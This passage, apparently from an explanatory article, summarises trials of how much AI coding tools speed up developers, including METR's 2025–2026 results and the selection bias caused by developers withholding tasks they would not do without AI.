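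The result doesn't apply to all programming. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that 96 Google engineers finished an assigned task about 21% faster with AI, though the margin of error was wide. Both trials compared AI with no AI, so neither tests whether a newer version of Composer saves more time than an older one.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger but considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part, probably in part because the pay was lower.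 Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record their time.

A reward based on continued use would count this reluctance to work without AI as evidence that AI helps. It may well be, but it also leads developers to withhold the tasks where they expect AI to help most, and METR needs those tasks in its trial to check whether the developers are right.
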